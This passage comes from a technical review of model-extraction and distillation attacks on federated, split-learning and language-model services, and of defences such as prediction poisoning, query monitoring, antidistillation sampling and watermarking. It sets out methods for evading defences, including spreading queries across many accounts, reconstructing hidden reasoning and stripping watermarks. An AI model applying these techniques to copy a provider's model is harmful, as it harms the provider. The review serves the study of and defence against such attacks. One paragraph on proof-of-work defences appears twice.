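Zhang and Ye simulated 50 clients and tested three existing methods of producing harmful updates, called LIE, Min-Sum and FedGhost. The table shows some results for CIFAR-10 with 20 attackers. Bulyan is an averaging method meant to resist malicious clients.

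| Harmful updates | Server's averaging method | Global model without an attack | Global model under attack | Attackers' combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIE | FedAvg | 61.3% | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| LIE | Bulyan | 59.4% | 16.2% | 51.6% |
| Min-Sum | FedAvg | 61.3% | 38.8% | 56.0% |
| FedGhost | FedAvg | 61.3% | 54.4% | 56.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the attackers' combined model beat the damaged global model in 35 of 36 configurations but was always less accurate than the global model would have been without an attack. An insider would have had a better model with less effort by behaving honestly, so FedThief makes sense only for someone who cares more about beating competitors than about accuracy.

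In the experiments with FedAvg and Min-Sum, 20 attackers reached 50.2% accuracy with only their private model and 56.0% with the combination, so they gained 5.8 percentage points from the other participants. Most of their accuracy therefore came from their own pooled data, which makes FedThief closer to poisoning than to stealing.

All the clients had evenly distributed data, although Zhang and Ye mention "varying levels of data heterogeneity" in the paper's conclusion. They acknowledge that the attack could work less well for attackers with unusual or unbalanced data.

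### Outsiders who query the finished model

Once a company puts a federated model behind an API, outsiders can train a substitute on its answers, as with any other model. In *Evaluating Query Efficiency and Accuracy of Transfer Learning-based Model Extraction Attack*, Ahamed, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether federated training changes the result of this attack. They used NVFlare, Nvidia's federated learning software, to train target models with five and ten clients, and compared them with centrally trained ones. They used two architectures, a basic convolutional network (CNN) and a ResNet, and three image datasets.

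They measured accuracy, fidelity and KL divergence, which compares the full probabilities rather than just the chosen class. For one input, it is

KL(f ‖ g) = Σₖ f_k(x) · ln( f_k(x) / g_k(x) ).

It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and rises as they differ.

These are the CIFAR-10 results after 25,000 queries, for copies trained from scratch:

| Architecture | Target's training | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity | KL divergence |
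|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | One place | 80.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% | 0.0207 |
| CNN | 5 clients | 80.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 0.0190 |
| CNN | 10 clients | 76.6% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 0.0198 |
| ResNet | One place | 76.2% | 68.4% | 66.9% | 0.00032 |
| ResNet | 5 clients | 81.1% | 68.1% | 68.2% | 0.00034 |
| ResNet | 10 clients | 82.4% | 68.9% | 68.4% | 0.00035 |

Federated training made little difference, as one would expect, because the attacker sees only the finished model's answers, however many clients helped to train it. Ahamed and colleagues' results don't support their introductory claim that federated learning is "particularly susceptible" to model stealing.

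The KL divergence figures need caution because they were about 55 to 65 times lower for the ResNet copies than for the CNN copies, even though the ResNet copies agreed with their targets less often. The figures may still be useful for comparing copies of the same architecture, where they generally fell as the number of queries rose.

The number of queries mattered much more than the number of clients. Against the ten-client CNN, the copy's accuracy rose from 53.1% with 5,000 queries to 73.1% with 25,000. Fewer queries were enough on easier datasets. With 5,000, copies of the CNN targets reached about 98.6% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 88% on Fashion-MNIST.

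Starting the copy from a pretrained ResNet, an approach called transfer learning, helped most when queries were scarce. Against the ten-client ResNet, it raised the copy's accuracy from 52.1% to 66.9% with 5,000 queries and from 68.9% to 76.1% with 25,000. Ahamed and colleagues say the last figure nearly matches the target's accuracy of 76.52%, but their main table lists this target at 82.39%, so the remaining gap is about 6 percentage points.

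The attacker also had an unusual advantage because the researchers split each training set in half, trained the target on one half and used the other for the attacker's queries. The study has no baseline model trained on the public labels of the attacker's images without querying the target.

### Models divided between several parties

In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different data about the same people, whereas clients in the systems described so far hold the same kind of data about different people. Yu and colleagues give the example of a bank that knows customers' financial transactions and an online shop that knows their purchases. Each trains its own part of the model, and they have to cooperate on every prediction. A party that leaves can no longer use the model, which gives it a reason to copy the parts it doesn't have.

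Split learning divides the network itself. Typically, the client runs the first few layers and a server with more computing power runs the rest. Many vertical systems also work this way, with each party running the first layers for its own data.

During training, the client sends the server the outputs of its last layer, called activations, and often the correct labels. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the error and returns a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each activation changed slightly. The client uses this gradient to update its own layers.

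Even a gradient can give away the server's part of the model. Suppose the client sends the activation 6, and the server multiplies it by a secret weight of 0.5 to predict 3. If the client says that the correct answer is 5, and the error is half the squared difference, the gradient is

(3 − 5) × 0.5 = −1.

If the client sends the same activation but claims the answer is 6, the gradient is −1.5. Raising the answer by 1 lowered the gradient by 0.5, so the secret weight must be 0.5. The client can then work out that the prediction was 3, although the server never sent it. Real networks have many weights and non-linear layers, so one subtraction isn't enough, but gradients still contain information about the weights.

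### Servers that copy the client's layers

Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2021), in *UnSplit*, showed how a server can copy the client's layers while following the training procedure exactly, so that the client has nothing to detect. The server needs no data, but it must know the architecture of those layers. Erdoğan et al. consider this assumption realistic because the researcher who runs the server may also have designed the model.

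The server sees an activation, a, but knows neither the input nor the weights that produced it. It starts with a random guess for both, x̃ and θ̃, and looks for values that minimise

‖ c(θ̃, x̃) − a ‖²,

where c is its copy of the client's layers. It improves the input while keeping the weights fixed, then improves the weights while keeping the input fixed, and repeats. An extra penalty on noisy images keeps the guessed input looking natural.

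Many combinations could fit. For example, a weight of 2 and an input of 3 give the same result as a weight of 3 and an input of 2. Finding a good fit therefore doesn't guarantee that the server has found the real weights, and the problem gets harder with more layers:

| Layers held by the client | Digits (original 98%) | Clothing (original 88%) | CIFAR-10 (original 71%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 86.1% | 58.0% |
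| 2 | 95.7% | 84.3% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 81.2% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 76.3% | 66.2% | 43.7% |
| 5 | 65.3% | 11.5% | 46.8% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.1% | 18.5% |

The figures are the copies' accuracy, and random guessing would give about 10%. The attack worked well on the two easy datasets when the client had at most three layers.

Erdoğan and colleagues also tested a defence that trains the client's layers to make their activations less closely related to the input. It gave no protection against stealing. On digits, with three client layers, the copy was 98.5% accurate, compared with 97.4% for the original and 93.8% for the copy made without the defence. Results may therefore vary a lot between runs.

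In some systems, the client keeps the last layer so that it doesn't have to reveal its labels. If it keeps only that layer and sends the gradients from one example at a time, the server can try every possible label and see which one would produce the gradient it received. Erdoğan and colleagues recovered the labels perfectly this way. The server can then use the labels to train its own last layer.

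*PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023) proposes a different attack, in which the server trains a "pseudo-client" to take the client's place. The attack doesn't require knowledge of the client's architecture, but it requires a small dataset for the same task. During the real training, the server's layers gradually adapt to the client's. The server uses successive versions of its layers to train the pseudo-client on the small dataset, so that it learns to produce activations those layers can use.

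Gao and Zhang say that PCAT suits complex cases, unlike UnSplit, and that it withstands the existing defence. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) objects that UnSplit requires knowledge of the client's architecture and works only on simple networks or datasets, while PCAT depends too much on having some of the private data. The objection to PCAT is serious for medical records, which a server may have no legal way to get, but it matters less for tasks with similar public data.

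### Clients that copy the server's layers

Li and colleagues studied how a client can steal the server's layers in split federated learning. In this setup, several clients train at once, and the server regularly averages their layers but keeps its own private and doesn't return predictions. A dishonest client knows its own layers exactly, knows the architecture of the server's layers, and can request gradients.

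One of their five attacks is gradient matching. The client trains a substitute for the server's layers, S, to return the same gradients as the real ones, V:

L = ‖ ∇ₓ ℓ( S(C(x)), y ) − ∇ₓ ℓ( V(C(x)), y ) ‖².

Here C is the client's part of the network, ℓ is the training error and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the input x. The client asks for gradients for the same input with different labels y, because each label reveals more information, as in the example with the secret weight.

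Two other attacks train the substitute on artificial inputs that the server's layers classify with little error. They create these inputs either one by one or with a generator. The remaining two attacks need some of the real training data. The simpler one doesn't use gradients. It attaches new layers to the client's own layers and trains the combined model on the labelled data.

The target was an 11-layer CIFAR-10 network with 91.9% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the copies produced by three of the attacks, and of a network trained from scratch on the same labelled data without the client's layers.

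| Training | Server's layers | Gradient matching | Generator | Labelled data and client's layers | Labelled data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2 | 92.0% | 91.9% | 92.1% | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 80.3% | 84.9% | 90.8% | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 12.5% | 18.8% | 70.3% | 49.6% |
| From scratch | 2 | 53.1% | 86.0% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| From scratch | 5 | 12.1% | 40.0% | 89.9% | 72.6% |
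| From scratch | 8 | 10.9% | 17.5% | 78.6% | 72.6% |

The attacker had 1,000 labelled images in the fine-tuning tests and 5,000 in the others, which explains why the last column changes.

Gradient matching copied two layers with 99.9% fidelity during fine-tuning. It needed images similar to the target's, in this case from CIFAR-100, and did worse with images of digits. It also failed when the substitute had a different architecture. When the model was trained from scratch, the server's weights changed so quickly that gradients from different moments were inconsistent, and the attack failed even against two layers. The researchers write that attacks without training data still reached about 86% against five layers in this situation, but their table gives that figure for two layers and at most 40% for five.

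The paper's headline result, over 90% accuracy against five server layers, comes from the attack that doesn't use gradients. This attack succeeded largely because it used the client's own layers, which the client received as part of normal training. With 1,000 images, these layers raised the accuracy from 49.6% to 90.8%. The study includes the baseline that many others lack, but a fairer one would start from a public pretrained network, which an attacker could download for free.

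Harder tasks also offered some protection. On CIFAR-100, the copy was more than 20 percentage points less accurate than the original.

Moving the point where the network is split protects one side but makes the other more vulnerable. If the server keeps more layers, clients find it harder to copy them, but the activations are closer to the clients' raw data and easier to turn back into images. The server can also copy a client's few layers more easily, as UnSplit showed. Li and colleagues suggest penalising large weights in the client's layers during training to make those layers less useful to an attacker. This made the attack less effective, but even the mildest penalty lowered the target's accuracy from 91.9% to 90.4%.

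### Stealing data is a different attack

Papers on federated and split learning often confuse attacks on models with attacks on data, perhaps partly because *UnSplit* does both at once. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists "functionality stealing", in which a server trains a pseudo-client, under data reconstruction. *Split Happens* (2025) includes training a copy of the client's model in its definition of model inversion, a term that normally means recovering inputs.

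Gradient leakage can also be confused with model stealing. In this attack, a server looks for an input that would produce the gradient a client sent, and can sometimes recover a training image. The server is stealing the client's data, not the model, which it already has in ordinary federated learning. Ahamed and colleagues blur this distinction when they argue that exchanging updates makes federated systems easier targets for model stealing, although their own attack never uses the updates.

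### Finding the client who leaked the model

If all clients receive the same model, the owner of a leaked copy can't tell who leaked it. The server can solve this by putting a different watermark in each client's copy, as in FedTracker and Merkle-Sign. Liang and Wang object that the server then has to read and change the model, which secure aggregation may prevent. In FedIPR, the clients add the watermarks themselves during training. This works with secure aggregation and can prove who owns a model, but according to Liang and Wang it can't identify the leaker.

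Their own method, FedCIP, finds the leaker by elimination. The server picks some of the clients for each cycle of one or more rounds, and those clients put a new watermark in the model. Each client has its own set of weights to mark, in which a positive weight stands for 1 and a negative weight for −1. The watermark in a leaked model shows which cycle the model came from, and the server's records show who took part. If models leak from several cycles, the leaker should be the client who took part in all of them.

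With K clients, of whom a fraction C take part in each cycle, Liang and Wang estimate the number of suspects after n leaks as

K · Cⁿ.

With ten clients and C = 0.5, this falls below 1 after four leaks, so they conclude that the server will catch the thief after four leaks on average.

This is too optimistic, because the formula treats the thief like every other client, even though the thief always remains a suspect. If the server picks five clients at random and the thief is always among them, each innocent client has a 4 in 9 chance of being picked too. After four leaks, an average of 0.35 innocent suspects remain, and the server can single out the thief only about 68% of the time. Liang and Wang also give the thief a 50% chance of being caught after the first leak, when there are still five suspects.

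FedCIP relies on repeated leaks to identify the thief. The finished model is probably the most valuable, and if every client receives it, leaking it once reveals little about who did it. Two thieves who take turns could also ensure that no single client fits all the leaks.

The watermark was robust in tests. Setting half the weights to zero, starting with the smallest, reduced the share of correctly detected bits by no more than 5%, and 50 rounds of further training had no effect. But the owner has to examine the suspect model's weights to read the watermark, which isn't possible if the thief only offers the model through an API.

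### Encrypting the model

Encryption protects the model from its own participants only if it covers the finished model as well as the messages sent during training. Yu and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection for vertical systems:

- The first hides the intermediate results that parties exchange, but parties may still see their own parameters and gradients.
- The second reveals nothing to a party except its own finished part of the model.
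- The third hides even that part from the party that holds it.

At the third level, the parties either make predictions on encrypted data or have a trusted party or protected hardware run the model. A participant then has no readable weights to sell. But computing on encrypted data is slow, and developers use limited forms of homomorphic encryption more often than the form that supports any calculation. *Split Happens* uses another technique, function secret sharing, which divides the server's work between two servers.

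### Fine-tuning someone else's language model

A company might want hospitals to fine-tune its language model on their medical notes without giving them the weights. Ordinary federated learning doesn't allow this, because each hospital needs the weights to run the model and calculate its updates. LoRA trains only added weights, but hospitals still need the original weights for both steps.

Split learning lets the company keep most of the model's layers on its server. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that the exchanged activations and gradients expose a broad attack surface. In one attack it describes, a malicious server tampers with the gradients to make a client's private data easier to reconstruct. The company is concerned instead that a client will copy the server's layers.

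Li and colleagues' results give some idea of that risk, although they come from small image classifiers. Fine-tuning helps attackers because the server's weights hardly change, so its gradients stay consistent. But gradient matching failed against eight layers, and a large language model has dozens of much bigger ones. A hospital that wanted its own copy would probably do better to distil one from the finished model's answers.

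## Defences and their limits

A provider can try to disrupt a theft while the attacker is sending queries, or wait until a suspicious copy appears and try to prove where it came from. An attacker's queries often look like a customer's, so most defences also make the service somewhat worse for honest customers.

### Returning less

Rounding the model's probabilities is probably the easiest defence to add. In the earlier logistic regression example, the attacker turned a probability of 0.8808 into log-odds of 2. If the service rounds the probability to 0.88, the attacker gets 1.99 instead, and if it rounds to 0.9, 2.20. Rounding prevents an exact copy but still allows a good one, and the attacker can use extra queries to help average out the errors. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to two or three decimal places weakened their equation-solving attack, but it still did much better than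 attacks that used only labels.

Returning only labels gives uneven protection. As earlier examples showed, it makes logistic regression models much harder to copy and can greatly reduce the accuracy of copied image classifiers, but it barely affected copies of BERT-based services. Customers also lose the confidence scores, which they may need, for example, to decide which fraud alerts to check first. *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) treats this loss of usefulness as a general consequence of restricting what a query reveals.

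### Poisoning the scores

The provider can also return scores that mislead anyone who trains on them. Orekondy and colleagues, who had built the Knockoff Nets attack, proposed such a defence in 2019 under the name Prediction Poisoning. Let y be the true probabilities for an input x, and let

u(y) = Σₖ yₖ · ∇ ln gₖ(x)

be the direction in which training on y would move the copy's parameters. The defender returns altered probabilities ỹ that maximise

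‖ u(ỹ)/‖u(ỹ)‖ − u(y)/‖u(y)‖ ‖², subject to Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ| ≤ ε.

The altered answer should disrupt the copy's training as much as possible while staying within ε of the original answer. The defender doesn't have the copy, so it calculates u with a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues reported that this defence multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85.

*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports how Prediction Poisoning affected the accuracy of a CIFAR10 target model. Accuracy was 91.56% without a defence, stayed the same at one setting of Prediction Poisoning, and fell to 89.45% at a stronger one. But accuracy depends only on the top label, and both settings also distort the scores that some customers use.

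An attacker can respond by ignoring the scores and using only the top label. If the defence never changes that label, this label-only attack gets the same answers as before. To hinder it, the service has to return wrong labels, which honest customers will also receive.

Adaptive misinformation is meant to give wrong labels only to attackers. It answers correctly when an input resembles the target's training data, and otherwise mixes in the output of a second model trained to avoid the right label. Increasingly strict thresholds for this resemblance reduced the same target's accuracy to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14%. The defence can work against an attacker who sends random photographs, but not against one who has images similar to the training data. According to *MISLEADER* (2025), most existing defences rely on the same assumption that attackers send unusual inputs.

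*QUEEN* (2024) tries to reverse the attacker's training step exactly. If ŷ is the target's true prediction and ŷ′ is the copy's current prediction, the service returns

ỹ = 2ŷ′ − ŷ.

Suppose the target gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.5. Returning the true answer, 0.6, would push the copy's probability up, while returning the reversed answer, 0.4, would push it down by the same amount. The defender has to guess what the copy currently predicts. Full reversal also isn't always possible. If the target gave 0.9 and the copy 0.3, the reversed answer would be −0.3, which isn't a valid probability.

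### Watching the queries

The provider can look for accounts that behave strangely instead of altering every answer. *PRADA* (2018) measures how far each new input is from the nearest earlier input by the same customer that received the same label. In normal use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who creates new inputs by taking fixed steps from old ones, as Papernot and colleagues did, produces many unusually similar distances. PRADA applies the Shapiro-Wilk test, a standard check for a bell curve, and raises an alarm when the result falls below a threshold. It detected all the earlier extraction attacks tested, with no false alarms.

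Attackers can avoid these patterns by sending natural photographs or by adding ordinary-looking queries to hide the suspicious ones. They can also spread their queries across many accounts, and the labs accused in 2026 reportedly used thousands. If a detector needs 1,000 queries from one account to identify an attack, an attacker can split 100,000 queries across 200 accounts so that each sends only 500. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this defeats PRADA, QUEEN and D-ADD because each account looks harmless by itself.

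Diao and colleagues propose making additional accounts less useful. A generative model's output depends on the prompt and a random seed, which the service normally picks anew for each query. Under their method, the seed depends on the topic of the prompt and how many times the account has asked about that topic. Two accounts that each ask their third question about fractions get the same seed, so their answers tend to be similar. A customer with one account still gets a new seed every time and can't notice a difference.

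In the simplest version, which ignores prompts, 50 accounts making 20,000 requests each would receive a million outputs, but only 20,000 different ones. For K accounts making T requests each, the bound on the copy's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 50 accounts, the bound is about seven times larger than it would be at the 1/√(KT) rate.

The team distilled a large Qwen model into smaller ones to test the full method:

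| Test | Student | Before distillation | Ordinary seeds | Shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH (competition maths) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
| HumanEval (coding) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students kept between 56% and 81% of their gains, though the paper's text gives smaller remaining gains on GSM8K than its table does. The test also favoured the defence, because the simulated distiller asked every question in ten different wordings. A distiller with enough different questions would have less need to do this.

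Attackers could also sort their questions by topic and send each topic through a single account. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this but think it would be hard to work out how the provider groups topics. A rough match might be enough, though. Among honest users, researchers who test a model from many accounts are the most likely to suffer, because they would get less varied answers.

### Making queries expensive

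*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) proposes a defence that leaves predictions unchanged but requires the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it can read them. For example, the computer may have to find a number whose hash (a scrambled digest) begins with a certain number of zero bits. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, so ten more zeros make the puzzle about 1,000 times harder.

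"Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work" proposes that users solve a computational puzzle before they receive a model's predictions. The provider makes the puzzle harder for accounts that it estimates have extracted more information. It bases this estimate on PATE, which was designed to measure how much a model's answers reveal about its training data. The paper reports that attackers need up to 100 times as much computation, while ordinary users need at most twice as much.

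The defence makes its estimate separately for each account, so an attacker can keep the puzzles easy by splitting queries across several accounts. It also works better against small attackers than large ones, because a company that can afford to train a language model may not be deterred by the cost of solving puzzles.

### Hiding a language model's reasoning

Summarising reasoning traces offers limited protection because, as described earlier, attackers can reconstruct usable reasoning from the summaries and answers.

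Zhang and colleagues trained their reconstruction model on an open model's traces, paired with summaries made to resemble GPT-5.4 mini's. OpenAI's API reports the number of hidden reasoning tokens for billing, which showed them how much the summaries left out. They also tested the method on R1, whose real traces are available for comparison. Even when they trained the reconstruction model on traces from a much weaker model, its output was 81% as long as R1's traces and had a word-overlap score of 53 out of 100.

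*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* used a simpler method, giving the summaries to a small Llama model with no special training for the task. The reconstructions didn't have to be accurate, because distillation only had to make the student more likely to find a correct solution at least once in many attempts. Reinforcement learning then made the student use the successful approaches more often.

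The paper argues that no defence applied to single responses can avoid this problem. A mathematician and a distiller who ask for the same proof both need its steps, so removing some would make the answer worse for both. The paper recommends looking for groups of related queries instead, though nobody has shown how to do this in real time when the queries come from many accounts. Summaries of the hidden reasoning are still somewhat useful because they make attackers do extra work and can keep passwords in that reasoning from reaching users.

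### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed a way to show reasoning traces while making them bad training material. The teacher model picks tokens that it considers plausible but that would harm a model trained on them. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a small proxy model, with parameters θ, to stand in for the attacker's unknown student. Calculate g, the gradient of the proxy's loss ℓ on a set of tasks.
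2. Make a second version of the proxy with parameters θ + εg, which is slightly worse at those tasks.
3. For each possible next token v, calculate Δ(v) = [ ln p(v; θ + εg) − ln p(v; θ) ] / ε.
4. Pick the next token with probability proportional to exp( ln p_T(v)/τ + λΔ(v) ), where p_T is the teacher's probability, τ is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence.

The teacher therefore favours tokens that have a higher probability under the damaged proxy than under the original proxy. For example, if the teacher initially gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their Δ values are −0.5 and 0.5, and λ and τ are both 1, the second token's probability rises to 0.64.

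This works because Δ(v) approximates how much the proxy's loss would rise if it trained on v. Measuring that directly would take a separate training step and evaluation for every token in the vocabulary. Savani and colleagues noticed that the same quantity is an inner product of two gradients, ⟨∇ℓ(θ), ∇ ln p(v; θ)⟩, so they could swap the gradients' roles. Running each of the two versions of the proxy once then gives Δ for every token.

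On GSM8K, the method let the teacher keep 70% accuracy while its traces made the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature until the traces were equally harmful reduced the teacher's accuracy to 20%. The method clearly beats random noise, but the undefended teacher scored about 87% in a later study, so full protection lowered its accuracy by about 17 percentage points, a loss few customers would accept.

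Customers may also get strange text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports ungrammatical passages, nonsensical tokens and endless repetition. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found traces that switched to another language in response to an English question. The final answer could still be right, so a provider that checks only the teacher's accuracy would miss these faults.

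### How students get around it

In the original tests, the student trained on every trace as received. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gave the student a simple way to adapt. The student estimates each trace's value v by checking whether training on it would reduce its loss on separate test questions, then weights the trace in proportion to exp(ηv), where η controls how selective the student is. A trace that repeats the word "raiding" over and over gets almost no weight.

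They also designed a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which picks tokens from a blend of the teacher and a weaker proxy:

p(v) ∝ p_T(v)^(1−γ) · p_proxy(v)^γ.

This reduces the probability of text to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, since a student model would probably learn the most from such text. Unlike antidistillation sampling, it doesn't require gradients.

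| Test | Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Adaptive student | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85× |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33× |

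Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K by about as many percentage points as it lowered the adaptive student's. This student only reweighted traces it already had, so a more resourceful attacker could probably do better.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, recovered much of the lost performance just by deleting repeated passages. They then let the attacker repeat a question when the answer was wrong. At the three weakest settings they tested, making twice as many queries as there were questions almost completely cancelled the defence. Honest customers also have to repeat questions when the defence makes answers worse, so an attacker who does this won't necessarily stand out. The attacker needs a way to recognise wrong answers, which is easy for maths problems with published solutions but harder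 for open-ended work.

Some APIs let customers write the beginning of the model's answer. When Libon and colleagues made every answer start with the word "First", the student gained about 5 more percentage points. Anthropic removed this feature starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Reinforcement learning also removed much of the defence's effect. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* tested settings that reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. After reinforcement learning, the students at the two lower settings almost caught up with one trained on clean traces. The damage to the students lasted only at the highest setting, where the teacher was too inaccurate to be worth copying or paying for.

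All of these results come from tests on maths problems, using student models with at most 3 billion parameters. They show that antidistillation sampling is weaker than it first appeared, but don't measure how much it would slow a large company trying to copy a leading model's coding skills.

### Cheaper and more selective versions

Other defences change when or how the provider damages the trace. DOGe fine-tunes the teacher's last layer to keep its answers useful while making its output differ from a proxy student's, according to *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026). This adds little delay, but changing the strength of the defence requires retraining the layer. *Hiding in Plain Sight* found that DOGe's traces changed topic abruptly or repeated themselves in different words. That paper's own method targets the few sentences in a trace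 that matter most to the reasoning.

Rewriting a finished trace avoids interfering with how the teacher reaches its answer. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reports that rewriting worked against students of up to 32 billion parameters, much larger than those in the other tests. But Allouah and colleagues found that another rewriting method could seriously reduce the quality of the traces.

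Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, apply their defence only to suspected distillers. They first calculate the average difference between the teacher's internal activations when it writes normally and when it writes in an awkward style. When a suspect sends a query, they add this difference, scaled to length 1 and written v̂, to each activation x:

x_new = x + α · ‖x‖ · v̂,

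where α sets the strength. The styles include dense jargon, irrelevant digressions and false starts, and the system switches between them from request to request. The suspect still gets mostly correct answers and may not discover the problem until after paying for the data and training a model on it.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that this defence consistently made student models worse while adding little computation. But it depends on a separate detector, which they assume the provider already has. Distillers whose accounts the detector misses still get clean answers, while honest customers it wrongly flags get digressions and jargon.

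*DistillGuard* (2026) used three benchmarks to test nine configurations of defences that alter a model's output, and found that most gave little protection against even the simplest attacker.

### Planting a watermark

A provider that can't prevent theft may still want to prove that it happened. An ordinary watermark for a classifier consists of trigger inputs, such as photographs with a small symbol in the corner, that the owner trains the model to mislabel in a particular way. The watermark survives if someone steals the model file. But an attacker who trains a copy on the model's answers never sends the model those triggers, so the copy may not learn to mislabel them.

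DAWN, which Szyller, Atli and colleagues proposed in 2019, creates the watermark from the attacker's own queries. The service deliberately gives wrong answers to less than 0.5% of them and records which ones. A secret key determines the choice, so the same input always gets the same answer and repeating a query reveals nothing. A copy trained on the answers learns many of the planted mistakes. The researchers reported an accuracy loss of 0.03% to 0.5%, but a hospital might object to any deliberately wrong answers.

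With entangled watermarks (Jia and colleagues, 2020), the owner trains the model to process triggers and normal examples with the same internal features, without adding deliberate mistakes on ordinary inputs. A copy that learns the normal task then tends to learn the triggers too, and removing them harms its performance on the task. In experiments, the owner needed fewer than 100 queries to claim ownership with 95% confidence, and the owner's model lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average.

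For language models, the watermark can be a statistical bias in word choice. In a scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the division depends on the preceding token. The model is slightly more likely to choose green tokens. Readers are unlikely to notice this, but the owner can detect it by counting the green tokens. Sander and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained on watermarked text acquires this bias. With access to that model's weights, they could detect the bias with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked.

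### The statistics of an ownership claim

To test for a watermark, the owner starts by assuming that the suspect model is innocent and calculates how often an innocent model would match the evidence by chance. Suppose the owner has n triggers, each with a secret label, and an innocent model gives the secret label with probability p. The chance of at least m matches is

P = Σ_{i=m}^{n} C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

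where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n.

If an innocent model has a 10% chance of matching each of 20 triggers, it will match two on average. The probability that it matches eight or more is about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,400. Eight matches are therefore strong evidence against a single suspect, but an owner who tests 1,000 innocent models has roughly a one in three chance of accusing at least one.

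The result also depends heavily on p. Suppose the triggers are ambiguous pictures that confuse most classifiers in the same way, so that an innocent model matches each with probability 0.3. It would then match eight or more of the 20 about 23% of the time, and eight matches would be almost no evidence of theft. The owner should estimate p by testing models known to be independent.

For text, even a convincing test doesn't show how the developer got the data. A model trained on public web pages may pick up a watermark from conversations other people have posted, even if its developer never queried the target.

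### Fingerprints and dataset inference

A fingerprint is a pattern the model already has, so the owner doesn't have to change the model or its answers. The owner might search for altered images that fool both the original model and copies made from it, but not models trained independently. A suspect model that makes the same mistakes on these images is probably a copy.

Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) introduced dataset inference, which uses the owner's training data as the fingerprint. A model's predictions tend to be more certain for its training examples, which lie further from its decision boundaries than new examples do. A copy can inherit part of this difference. The owner measures these distances in the suspect model for some private training examples and some unseen ones, then tests whether the averages differ by more than chance would explain. The researchers claimed that an owner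 could identify a stolen model with over 99% confidence after revealing only 50 training examples.

*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) showed that dataset inference can wrongly identify a model as stolen when it was trained on different data from the same source as the owner's. It can also miss a stolen model if the thief uses adversarial training, which trains the model to resist slightly altered inputs. This changes the model's decision boundaries and somewhat reduces its accuracy.

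### Removing the evidence and forging it

Removal attacks work on most kinds of evidence that a model was copied. Lukas and colleagues (2021) tested watermarks for image classifiers against many of these attacks, including further training, deleting small weights and distilling the copy into another model. They concluded that none of the schemes they tested was robust in practice.

An attacker can weaken a text watermark by having another model paraphrase the answers before training a student model on them. In 2025, Pan and colleagues also removed inherited watermarks after training, by estimating the student's bias toward certain tokens and cancelling it as the student generates text. This kept more of what the student had learned than paraphrasing did.

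A dishonest owner can also invent evidence. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu and colleagues altered images to fool many independently trained models in the same way, then presented them as triggers or fingerprints. In the numerical example, this is like claiming that p is 0.1 after choosing pictures for which it is close to 1. The false claims always succeeded against the schemes they studied and also worked against Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

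Making owners register their triggers in advance wouldn't solve this, because the same images may also fool models trained later. A neutral judge could create the triggers or check them against independent models, but either step would make claims slower and more expensive.

*Proof-of-Learning* proposes a record of the training process that another party can check by repeating some of the steps. This could help a developer show that they didn't take someone else's weights. It is less useful in a distillation case, because the distiller did train the copy and the dispute is about where the training data came from.

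### Why accurate answers are training data

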